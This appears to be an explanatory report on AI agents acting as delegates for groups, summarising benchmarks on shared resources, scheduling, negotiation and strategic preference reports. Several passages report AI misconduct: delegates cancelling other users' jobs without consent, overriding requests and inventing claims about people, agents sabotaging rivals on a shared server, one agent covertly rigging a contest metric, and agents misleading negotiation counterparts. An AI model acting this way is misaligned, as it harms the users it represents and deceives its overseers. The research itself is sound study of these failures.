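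### One shared agent against a team of delegates

*Worse Together* measures how much groups lose by using delegates. Paliskara and colleagues wrote 77 scenarios in four environments, each with a shared resource that can't satisfy every request.

- In the *API key* environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the allowance is 100 million.
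- In the *merge queue*, four programmers each want a faulty code change fixed and merged before a release. They share one or two test machines and can't all finish in time.
- In the *clinic*, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic. Fitting one in means moving a routine patient's appointment. Each caller has a delegate, so teams have 17 to 52 agents.
- In the *personal assistant* environment, 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip booking. One of them makes an explicit request, for example to have just a side dish, or to cover more of the cost than the others do.

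In the API key and merge queue environments, the score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best achievable value. This is a sum rule with weights that the researchers chose. In the API key environment, the agents never see those weights and have to infer them from the deadlines and consequences that users describe. In the clinic environment, a run succeeds when the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. The personal assistant score depends only on whether the final order or booking meets the one explicit request, not on how well the plan suits everyone else.

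The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8 Max, though not every model in every environment. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with a shared agent, 20 times with delegates that could message one another and 20 times with delegates that couldn't. In the API key and merge queue environments, they also tested a single user who had the whole resource. They plan to release 74 scenarios, all but the three from the merge queue environment, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

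The table compares the shared agent with delegates that could exchange messages.

| Environment | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, delegates | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

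In the personal assistant environment, the shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the delegates did. It also did better in the nine scenarios that involved safety, such as one where someone must eat early because of a medication schedule.

Delegates that couldn't message one another almost completely failed in two environments. They scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5 in the API key environment, and they rarely honoured the request in the personal assistant environment.

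The effect of dividing information is clearest in the clinic. When each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's delegates succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the shared agent's 96.8%. When the same kind of information arrived over two to five calls, the delegates' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the shared agent's was 92.6%.

Messaging didn't solve this. With four of the five models, clinic delegates did at least as well without messages as with them. With Opus 5, they succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. All the delegates could read and write the same patient notes, so they had another way to pass on facts. A group of friends might similarly do better with a shared page listing everyone's dates, budget and requests than with messages between their delegates.

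### Stalling, overrides and invented claims

In the API key environment, most delegates in large teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 delegates that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or from between two and three delegates to between one and two. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so the tasks may explain some of the decline. Teams tended to score lower when a smaller share of delegates acted, when delegates started later, and especially when they spent tokens on jobs that never finished.

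This is almost the opposite of the budget example, where every delegate grabs too much. Paliskara and colleagues think no delegate took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

GPT and Qwen delegates killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 delegates averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 delegates never did it. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is possible because killing a minor job can free tokens for an important one, and the score includes no penalty for cancelling another user's work. Paliskara and colleagues still consider the takeovers undesirable. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

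In the personal assistant environment, 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one *override*, an edit that went against a user's request and left that user worse off, such as removing a dish they had asked for. Delegates also made unfounded claims about people in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. In the trip example, Ben's delegate might tell the others that Chloe is happy with the city when nobody has asked her. Chloe's delegate could correct this, but the correction helps only if the others read it before they book.

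The study has stronger evidence about the timing of messages than about overrides or invented claims, and it doesn't establish that either of those caused the poor results. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, somebody had sent the request to the delegate that placed the order. But in only 47% to 67% of them was the message in that delegate's context, the text the model works from, when it ordered. When the message was there, 56% to 68% of orders honoured the request, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

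The software caused part of the problem, because its message delivery let a delegate place the order before a waiting message reached its context. But even when the request was in their context, delegates failed to honour it at least about a third of the time.

Clinic delegates often failed because they pressed their own patient's case too weakly. When Opus 5's delegates missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's delegates tended to offer a place on a waiting list, give self-care advice or direct the patient to the emergency department. Missing information explains only some of these failures. When facts were spread over several calls, the delegate handling the case had all the urgent facts by its last action for 57% of the patients Opus 5 missed. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5, since a single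 agent ever had all the facts for only 47% of the patients it missed.

### Which fixes worked where

In the API key environment, adding a team lead raised scores at every team size, whether the lead only advised or had control. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the shared agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

The merge queue results suggest that knowing the release manager's priorities matters more than having a lead. Delegates left to themselves merged only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes in order of value, compared with 97% to 100% for the shared agent. The researchers then added a lead, told everyone the priorities and had the lead drop the lowest-ranked change at the start. Both models' teams reached 97% of the best achievable value, though this test had only five runs per scenario. Without a lead, Opus 5's delegates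 did about as well once they were told the priorities, while Sonnet 5's also needed an instruction to drop the lowest-ranked change.

Three friends have no release manager, so they would have to agree on a priority list themselves before they could give it to their delegates. But they wanted the delegates to settle their disagreement over priorities.

Clinic delegates improved when the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, to use relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The shared agent scored lower, at 84.3% and 74.2%, but it didn't get these instructions, so the results don't show that delegates are better when both are well instructed.

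The researchers repeated the group-order runs in which delegates had failed to honour the request, this time with different fixes. The table shows how often the new runs succeeded.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the delegate reads its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

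A lead made no difference, because a lead can order too early as easily as the others. Written rules against overriding others and ordering early helped somewhat, but the delegates still did much worse than the shared agent and overrode one another. The first row also shows how much chance affects the results, since nearly half of Opus 5's failures became successes when nothing was changed.

No real people took part. Language models helped write every scenario, and the simulated users can't step in when a delegate has done nothing all evening, as a real user might. Claude models judged whether a takeover had consent and whether a claim was invented, and the researchers didn't check those labels against human judgement. The main scores are more reliable because they come directly from the logs.

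Repeating the MAMUBench experiments takes a lot of compute and time. Running all 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 delegates that can exchange messages uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Running all the set-ups one after another uses about 5.4 billion tokens and takes about 370 hours.

### When users' tasks contradict each other

The groups in *Worse Together* compete for resources but can reach useful compromises. Anthropic tested agents whose tasks allowed no compromise. Three copies of the same model worked on the same server, and each had to convert a piece of server software from Python into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 such episodes with each model and observed each episode for four hours.

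Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Some episodes ended with one agent locking the others out, with all but one giving up, or with a truce, while others never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. But more capable agents weren't reliably more peaceful. The two Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and in some runs they then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce.

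In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the decision with the users. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the software perform best. In Anthropic's example, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

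At most one user could have got the language they wanted. But the users hadn't agreed to a contest, and speed may not have been what they cared about. One might have chosen Go because the whole team already knew it. Anthropic counts a truce whenever all the agents agree on a resolution, so the 98% figure measures agreement between the agents, not how well they served their users. The right question is in the title of a commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026).

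The friends' delegates could do something similar by agreeing on the trip with the most restaurants within walking distance. The city trip would win, and Chloe's delegate could accept the result without telling her that she could have held out for the coast.

### A test of loyalty

Delegates can also fail their users by being too accommodating. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests for this by having an assistant negotiate meeting times for one user. The assistant knows how much the user values each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another agent asks for a meeting when the user is busy, and the two agents have up to ten rounds to find another slot. At least three slots are free for both sides.

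The benchmark scores the result by *outcome optimality*:

$$\frac{v(\text{agreed slot}) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

Here $v$ is the user's value for a slot, and the minimum and maximum are over the slots when both people are free. If Ana values those slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, they score 1, 0.43 and 0.

An assistant can get a good slot just because the other agent happens to offer one. A second score, *due diligence*, therefore measures the share of the assistant's decisions that match what a fixed procedure would do in the same position. The procedure checks the relevant information, opens with a proposal that suits the user and concedes only after trying better options.

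Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The four models nearly always arranged a meeting, but the average outcome was below the midpoint between the user's best and worst slots. Each model scored at least 0.5 on both measures in more than half of the calendar tasks, including 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini, so Gemini's average outcome in those results was at least 0.45. Telling the assistants to check every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 but barely affected GPT-4.1's.

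The same models did far worse at haggling over a price, giving away nearly all the available gain. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of those tasks. In roughly 90% of tasks, the other three negotiated diligently but still got a poor price. The other side always made the first offer, which may partly explain these results.

These scores measure loyalty to one user, not group utility. Microsoft made the other person's preferences the inverse of the user's. If that means one minus the user's value, Ana's slots are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 to her colleague, and every slot has a total of 1, so the sum rule ranks them equally. If not meeting is worth 0 to both, the middle slot is best under the Nash product and the worst-off rule, but Ana's assistant scores only 0.43 for it. A perfect score requires the colleague to accept the slot that is worst for them, so two assistants negotiating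 with each other can't both do well on this benchmark.

### How hard a delegate should press

People disagree about whether Ana's assistant should aim for a perfect score. Microsoft compares delegates to attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality, and thinks AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for group scheduling, describes delegates in the same terms but also measures fairness across the group.

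The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how to represent a client vigorously while respecting a reasonable outcome. The report, summarised by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment.

The argument for a delegate pressing hard for its own user is that the other users have delegates too. If Chloe's delegate doesn't argue for the lake, nobody will. Giving weight to everyone's utility can also hurt the person whose tastes differ most. Suppose each delegate scores a trip by its own user's utility plus $\lambda$ times the combined utility of the other two. At $\lambda = 0$ the score counts only its own user's utility, and at $\lambda = 1$ it counts all three users equally.

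| Weight on the other users ($\lambda$) | Ana's delegate prefers | Ben's delegate prefers | Chloe's delegate prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | City | City | Lake |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | City | City | Coast |
| Above 0.75 | City | City | City |

Making the delegates more considerate changes only the position of Chloe's delegate. When all three count everyone equally, they immediately agree on the city, where Chloe's utility is 1. They then act like three copies of a shared agent that uses the sum rule. If they maximized the worst-off friend's utility instead, all three would choose the lake. So an instruction to consider other people must also specify how to weigh them.

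One reason for restraint is that if every delegate presses as hard as it can, the friends may lose both the lake and the coast while their delegates argue. Hard bargaining can also damage relationships, and Microsoft acknowledges that its scores don't measure this harm. An assistant that forces a senior executive into an inconvenient meeting may get a high score and still serve its user badly.

This second point doesn't really conflict with loyalty. If Chloe cares about her friends' happiness and wants them to invite her again, a loyal delegate should take that into account. The harder cases involve strangers the user will never meet again, such as the other side in a one-off sale. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers offer a partial answer. They forbid a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to somebody on the other side, but they don't require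 the lawyer to look after that person's interests.

That division of labour works best when both sides have capable lawyers and can go to court. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. A delegate that presses as hard as a lawyer would may therefore meet much less resistance, particularly if the other person has a weaker delegate or none.

Ruthless agents may not gain their users much. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, half the agents were told to be ruthless and half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one had six times that effect. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some cooperative agents deliberately took books their users had ranked lower so everyone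 would get one.

Colliander also describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. This is weaker support for restraint than it sounds, because a delegate can be friendly while conceding nothing.

*Worse Together* suggests a way to combine the two views. In the clinic, delegates served the whole group better when they insisted more firmly on appointments for their own patients, and success was measured partly by whether displaced patients got a new time. In the group orders, delegates caused trouble by acting without reading what others had said. A delegate could therefore argue strongly for its user but be careful when acting on its own. Chloe's delegate can make the best honest case for the lake, but it shouldn't book it before the others have replied,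 or cancel Ana's booking to free up the money.

A delegate also needs to know what it may agree to. In Project Deal, Anthropic's agents closed sales without checking with their users. Colliander reports that Anthropic is now considering how often a delegate should check with its user, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company has also explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

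Such a document could make a delegate's promises more credible, because the others could see that it had permission to make them. It could also protect the user from a delegate that gives in too easily. Chloe might authorise her delegate to accept the lake or the coast straight away, but require it to ask her before agreeing to the city.

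## Misreported preferences and the limits of disclosure

Every way of choosing a joint plan relies on what the users or their delegates report. The wrong numbers discussed so far came from honest mistakes, but users can also have a reason to mislead the agent.

Suppose Chloe knows that the friends' shared agent will use the Nash product. If everyone answers honestly, the agent picks Coast, with a product of 216. If she rates Coast 2 instead of her true 4, its product falls to 108, the agent picks Lake, with 150, and she gets 5 instead of 4.

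Doubling all her numbers wouldn't have helped, because that doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product. She had to change their proportions. People can also gain from false reports under the sum and worst-off rules.

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result | What the liar gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Coast | Chloe reports Lake honestly but Coast as 2 | Lake | 5 instead of 4 |
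| Sum | City | Chloe reports Lake as 10 | Lake | 5 instead of 1 |
| Worst-off | Lake | Ana reports Lake as 3 | Coast | 9 instead of 6 |

Under the Nash product, Chloe's lie reduces Ana's utility by 3 and Ben's by 1. It lowers the friends' total from 19 to 16 but raises the lowest utility from 4 to 5, so not everyone would agree that it made the plan worse.

One person's lie can prompt another person to lie. If Ana also reports both the coast and the lake as 3, City wins with 90 and Chloe gets only 1. Chloe could then claim that she would rather stay home than go to the city. The Nash rule would have to exclude City, and the friends would go to the lake, where Ana gets 6 instead of the 9 she would get if everyone were honest. People planning a weekend rarely calculate this far ahead, but a delegate could test thousands of possible reports in a moment.

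### Why better voting rules don't solve this

Asking for rankings instead of numbers limits how much people can exaggerate, but they can still gain by lying. Under the Borda count, City and Coast tie at 6 points if the friends rank the trips honestly. If the agent breaks ties in favour of City, Chloe can rank Coast above Lake, which gives Coast 7 points and gets her the coast instead of the city.

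The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is general. It applies to any rule that turns people's rankings into a single winner if the rule:

- accepts every possible ranking;
- leaves nothing to chance;
- lets each of at least three options win for some combination of rankings.

Any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, without using chance and with at least three possible winners, either always picks one particular person's favourite or can be manipulated, meaning that for some combination of preferences somebody gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975 (Endriss, 2017, *Strategic Manipulation*). Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers ratings. If a procedure doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes, it can't give everybody a move that is best whatever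 the others do, unless one person decides everything.

Relaxing a condition can make it best for people to report their preferences honestly, but it may also lead to a worse plan. For example, when a vote has only two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. But someone still has to choose those two options, and that choice may decide the result.

The friends could also draw a name and let that person choose the trip. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but they would go to the city two times out of three. Their average utilities would be 8.67 for Ana, 7.67 for Ben and 2.33 for Chloe. The product of these is about 155, well below Coast's 216.

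Honesty is also easier to achieve when the options lie along a line and everybody prefers options closer to their favourite. Suppose Ana wants to spend 300 per person on the trip, Ben 250 and Chloe 150. If the agent sets the budget at the average, Chloe can lower it from 233 to 183 by answering 0. She couldn't lower the budget if the agent used the middle answer, 250.

The trips also happen to fit this pattern, in the order City, Coast, Lake, Park. The friends' favourites are City, City and Lake, so the middle one is City. This rule gives all three a reason to be honest, but Chloe gets a trip worth 1 to her.

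### What people and models actually do

The theorem doesn't show how often people can gain by lying, how much they would gain or whether they would try. Chloe needs a fairly good idea of other people's numbers to know which lie will work. Suppose she reports the coast as 1, but Ana values the lake at only 3. City then wins with 90, against 75 for Lake and 54 for Coast. Chloe gets a utility of 1, although she would have got the coast by reporting honestly.

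*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether language models can find a dishonest ballot that gets them a better outcome than an honest one. A model sees the other voters' ballots and submits its own, and a program checks every ballot the model could have submitted. The test distinguishes a model that finds such a ballot from one that miscalculates and one that lies when it has nothing to gain.

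Experiments on matching, in which a procedure assigns people to partners or places according to their rankings, suggest that AI models sometimes misreport their preferences, whether or not it helps them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misreported under one manipulable procedure got partners they liked better, but under a more complicated procedure, misreporting often left them worse off. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested a matching procedure in which an honest ranking is always best, and all four families of models still misreported. People often make the same mistake, so proving that a rule rewards honesty doesn't guarantee honest answers.

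### Buying and selling with private values

A similar problem affects trade between two people. Suppose Ben wants to buy Chloe's spare festival ticket, and each knows only what it is worth to them. Ideally, they would trade whenever Ben values it more. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when the ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then do all of the following:

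- complete every worthwhile trade and no others;
- make honesty the best policy for each side if the other is honest;
- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- work without money from outside.

Suppose the ticket could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each of them, with all values equally likely. Both write down a price, and if Ben's is at least as high as Chloe's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In the standard solution, Ben offers two-thirds of his value plus 8.3, and Chloe asks for two-thirds of hers plus 25. If the ticket is worth 60 to Ben and 40 to Chloe, he offers 48.3 and she asks for 51.7, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total.

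On average, this procedure captures about 84% of the possible gains, the most any procedure can achieve here without outside money or forcing people to take part. So the theorem rules out a perfect procedure but still allows a fairly good one. The theorem doesn't apply if both know that Ben values the ticket above 50 and Chloe values it below 50, because they can trade at 50.

The friends' side deals can resemble a sale, even though the trip isn't one. If Ben agrees to the coast in return for choosing the dates, he has a reason to overstate how much he is giving up.

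### Paying for influence

Payments can make it best for each person to report their preferences honestly. Suppose the friends' utilities are amounts of money and the agent picks City using the sum rule. Each friend then pays for any loss that their presence causes the others. Without Ben, the best trip for Ana and Chloe would be Coast, worth 13 to them together. City is worth only 11 to them, so Ben pays 2. Ana and Chloe pay nothing, because if either were left out, no trip would be worth more than City to the other two.

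Chloe can still get the lake by reporting that it's worth 10 to her. But that would lower Ana and Ben's combined utility from 19 to 11, so she would pay 8 for a trip worth 5 to her. She is better off reporting honestly, and so are the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out, because the mechanism restricts which preferences people can have. It assumes that everyone values each plan at some amount of money and always prefers to pay less.

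Friends would have several reasons to dislike it. Ben's payment of 2 generally has to go outside the group, because sharing it among the friends can give them a new reason to lie. Chloe still goes to the city and gets no compensation. If she is short of money, the amounts she can offer will also understate how much she cares. Ana and Ben can also cheat together, because if Ana reports that the city is worth 12 to her, Ben's payment falls to zero at no cost to her.

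It is more natural for those who like the plan to compensate those who don't, but this removes the incentive to be honest. If the friends share the gain from City equally, Ana pays 3.33 and keeps 6.67. If she reports values of 8 for the city and 6 for the coast, she pays only 2 and keeps 8. A popular account of economic theory from the Nobel Prize (2018) describes people understating their gain from a joint project to contribute less.

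Such payments are even less useful among colleagues, since few offices would let someone buy a better meeting time. They may be more practical between software agents. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept each agent's answer and supporting evidence fixed and changed only the rewards for the confidence it reported. When the rewards depended only on selection, agents raised their reported confidence by 0.218, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Rewarding accuracy as well cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. Two compensation schemes sharply reduced the distortion in a test where agents had a tool to calculate their rewards.

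### What happens when agents know each other's values

Honest reports can also hurt the person who makes them if they reach someone else's agent. Suppose Ana's delegate learns that Chloe values the city at 1 and staying home at 0. It can insist on the city or no trip, because Chloe would rather go than stay home. If it knew only that the city was her least favourite trip, it might offer the coast in case she would otherwise stay home. But if it knew nothing about her tastes, it might never consider the coast.

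In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in simulated markets. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mostly by having copies of the same model deal with one another. They told each agent to maximise its own gains and varied the information it had about the others.

| Task | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
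|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap goods | Own values | Also how the other agent ranks the goods | Also the other agent's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller haggle over one item | Own value or cost, and the possible range | Also whether any price would benefit both | Also the other side's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers trade in an auction | Own value or cost | Also the order of buyers' values and of sellers' costs | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

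Going from coarse to full information helped some models and hurt others. The scores below are percentages of the largest possible total gain.

| Task | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Swapping goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Swapping goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Swapping goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
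| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

The falls were largest in the auction, a *double auction* in which buyers and sellers all name a price at once and can't revise it. The highest bidder is paired with the seller asking least, the second highest with the seller asking second least, and so on. Each pair in turn trades halfway between their two prices, until trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

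Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If each knows the other's number, the seller may ask for 90 and the buyer may offer 50, and they lose a trade worth 60. The agents did roughly this when they had full information. With every model, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs, and with every model but one, buyers offered less relative to their values. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but their offers and asking prices were too far apart.

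When agents swapped goods, knowing exact values often led them to make what Erdogan and colleagues call *extractive* counteroffers. These raise the proposer's gain but lower both the other side's gain and the total. Chloe's delegate would make one by answering a proposal of the coast with the lake, because Chloe would gain 1 and her friends would lose 4. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for this, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 extractive counteroffers per negotiation. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points, while the first lost 22.5.

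In haggling, full information could produce more deals but less even ones. With a limit of six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average balance of its deals from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale where an equal split scores 1. The seller took 98.7% of the gain when it made the first offer with full information.

### How far this applies to a shared trip

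The auction results are a poor guide to how much the friends should expect to lose. Traders in the auction get one chance, but delegates planning a trip can respond to a refusal with another proposal. Friends also have to get along afterwards, so their delegates might not try to maximise only their own users' gains.

The results for swapping goods are more relevant, because those agents had to find a good exchange as well as divide the benefits. The balance between these jobs changed with the task's complexity. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, full information worked better than coarse information for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's score rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Detailed preferences may therefore be more useful when the friends can combine dates, places and rooms in a thousand ways than when they have four fixed trips.

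These experiments leave out two features of group planning. The researchers gave agents the true values, so users couldn't distort them. Each deal also involved only two parties, so two agents couldn't use what they knew about a third to choose a plan the third had to accept.

### Signals in offers and messages

Agents also reveal information through their offers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models that newer ones have since surpassed. They recorded binding offers separately from messages and scored the offers and deals, but not whether the messages were true. The study therefore provides evidence about strategic pricing but doesn't establish whether training makes agents more or less honest.

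The most successful seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price and then made large concessions. It got 77% of the available gain when it made a deal, and it closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about two-thirds of its remaining gain each round. It got only 24.3% of the gain and closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues think its quick concessions showed sellers how much it would pay.

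They then trained two smaller Qwen models. Imitating another model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain in most tests but often made them lose deals. When the larger of the two sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised this rate to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gain returned to about where it had started. The gain-based part of the reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a loss, so training favoured closing deals.

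*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how honest agents were about their price limits. A language model scored their statements from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one agent knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. These agents rarely told outright lies, but they often misled the other side. For example, one seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

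Agents didn't benefit from misleading the other side, since the agent that knew less got 58% to 70% of the gain. But training a small Qwen model to earn more led it to win better prices and become less honest. In one version, the average price was so high that buyers lost money. Training buyers and sellers together reduced their combined gains in some tests because they closed fewer deals. A company that trains agents only on what they win for their users could therefore unintentionally make them less honest.

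### Comparing the remedies

The friends could tell a trusted shared agent everything and let it reveal only the plan. Erdogan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a mediator proposed exchanges to maximise the total gain and both agents had to agree to each one. The mediator came close to the maximum with full information, but direct negotiation on the same markets worked better when the information was coarse than when it was full. Exact values did less harm when the mediator used them to find a good deal for both sides.

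This arrangement prevents Ana's delegate from using Chloe's numbers against her, but it doesn't stop Chloe from lying to the shared agent. The agent also needs a suitable rule, because one that maximised the total would still select the city. It must keep secrets too, which models still do imperfectly in group conversations. The plan itself also reveals information about people's preferences. If Ana knows Ben's numbers and that the agent used the Nash product, she can infer from the choice of Coast that Chloe values the city less than 60% as much as the coast.

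If the friends use delegates, sharing rankings is a reasonable compromise. Rankings are enough to rule out Park, and if Chloe leaves staying home off her list, they don't reveal that she would accept the city if she had to. But the delegates can't tell from rankings how much she dislikes the city. They could exchange rankings with one another and send exact numbers only to a mediator, which would give the mediator the detail it needs without helping the delegates bargain harder. Rankings alone would have been a bad choice for Claude Sonnet 5 in the swapping task, where exact values raised its score by 13.5 points.

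Users can limit what a delegate may reveal as well as what it may accept. If Chloe's delegate has to ask her before agreeing to the city, she might also forbid it to tell anyone that she could say yes. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on limits like these in simulated disputes and sales. The models revealed their user's lowest acceptable terms in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. Sixteen of the 17 revealed those terms more often than they agreed to something worse.

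Liu also measured how much a program could lose by making such a disclosure. A rule-following program captured 70% of the best achievable gain on average, but none of it when it added a sentence stating its limit. This was a deliberate worst case in which the simulated opponent always offered exactly that limit and refused to move. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that real models often fail to use such knowledge.

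Instructions alone are weak protection. For one model, Liu added code to block unauthorised agreements, which prevented nearly all of them but did nothing about disclosure. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests checking each outgoing message, since a delegate needs the secret for its own reasoning. But the others can still infer preferences from a delegate's offers and responses, for example if Chloe's delegate rejects the city immediately but hesitates over the coast. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding controlled randomness to offers, which makes such inferences harder.

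People can also use limits to exaggerate. Suppose Chloe tells her delegate to refuse anything worth less than 5 to her, and Ana tells hers to refuse anything worth less than 9. Chloe's limit rules out the city, the coast and the park, while Ana's rules out the lake. If both delegates obey, all three friends stay home, although the coast would have given them 9, 6 and 4.

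## Whether the people represented are better off, and whether they notice

Suppose the friends go to the coast. Whether this was good for Chloe depends on how it is measured. By the original table, she gains 4 over staying at home. If she compares all four trips, she ranks the coast second, after the lake. If she fills in a satisfaction survey, she might answer 6 out of 7, because she was expecting the city and never heard that the lake was possible.

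People use "utility" for three measures that can conflict. A *measured gain* is the user's result on a scale that somebody chose beforehand, such as money earned. A *ranking of results* shows which outcome the user prefers after seeing the alternatives. *Reported satisfaction* depends heavily on what the user expected. An agent could make Chloe more satisfied with the coast just by warning her that the group would probably choose the city.

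### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic collected all three kinds of evidence in Project Deal, a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In short interviews, Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then haggled with the other agents on Slack, with $100 to spend.

Four copies of the market ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey before learning which one was real. The real one was one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

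The table compares Opus with Haiku on each kind of measure.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Could this easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | No (p = 0.030) |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | No (p = 0.015) |
| Ranking of results | 17 people preferred their Opus market, 11 their Haiku market | Yes (p = 0.345) |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | Yes (p = 0.378) |
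| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as even) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Almost no difference |

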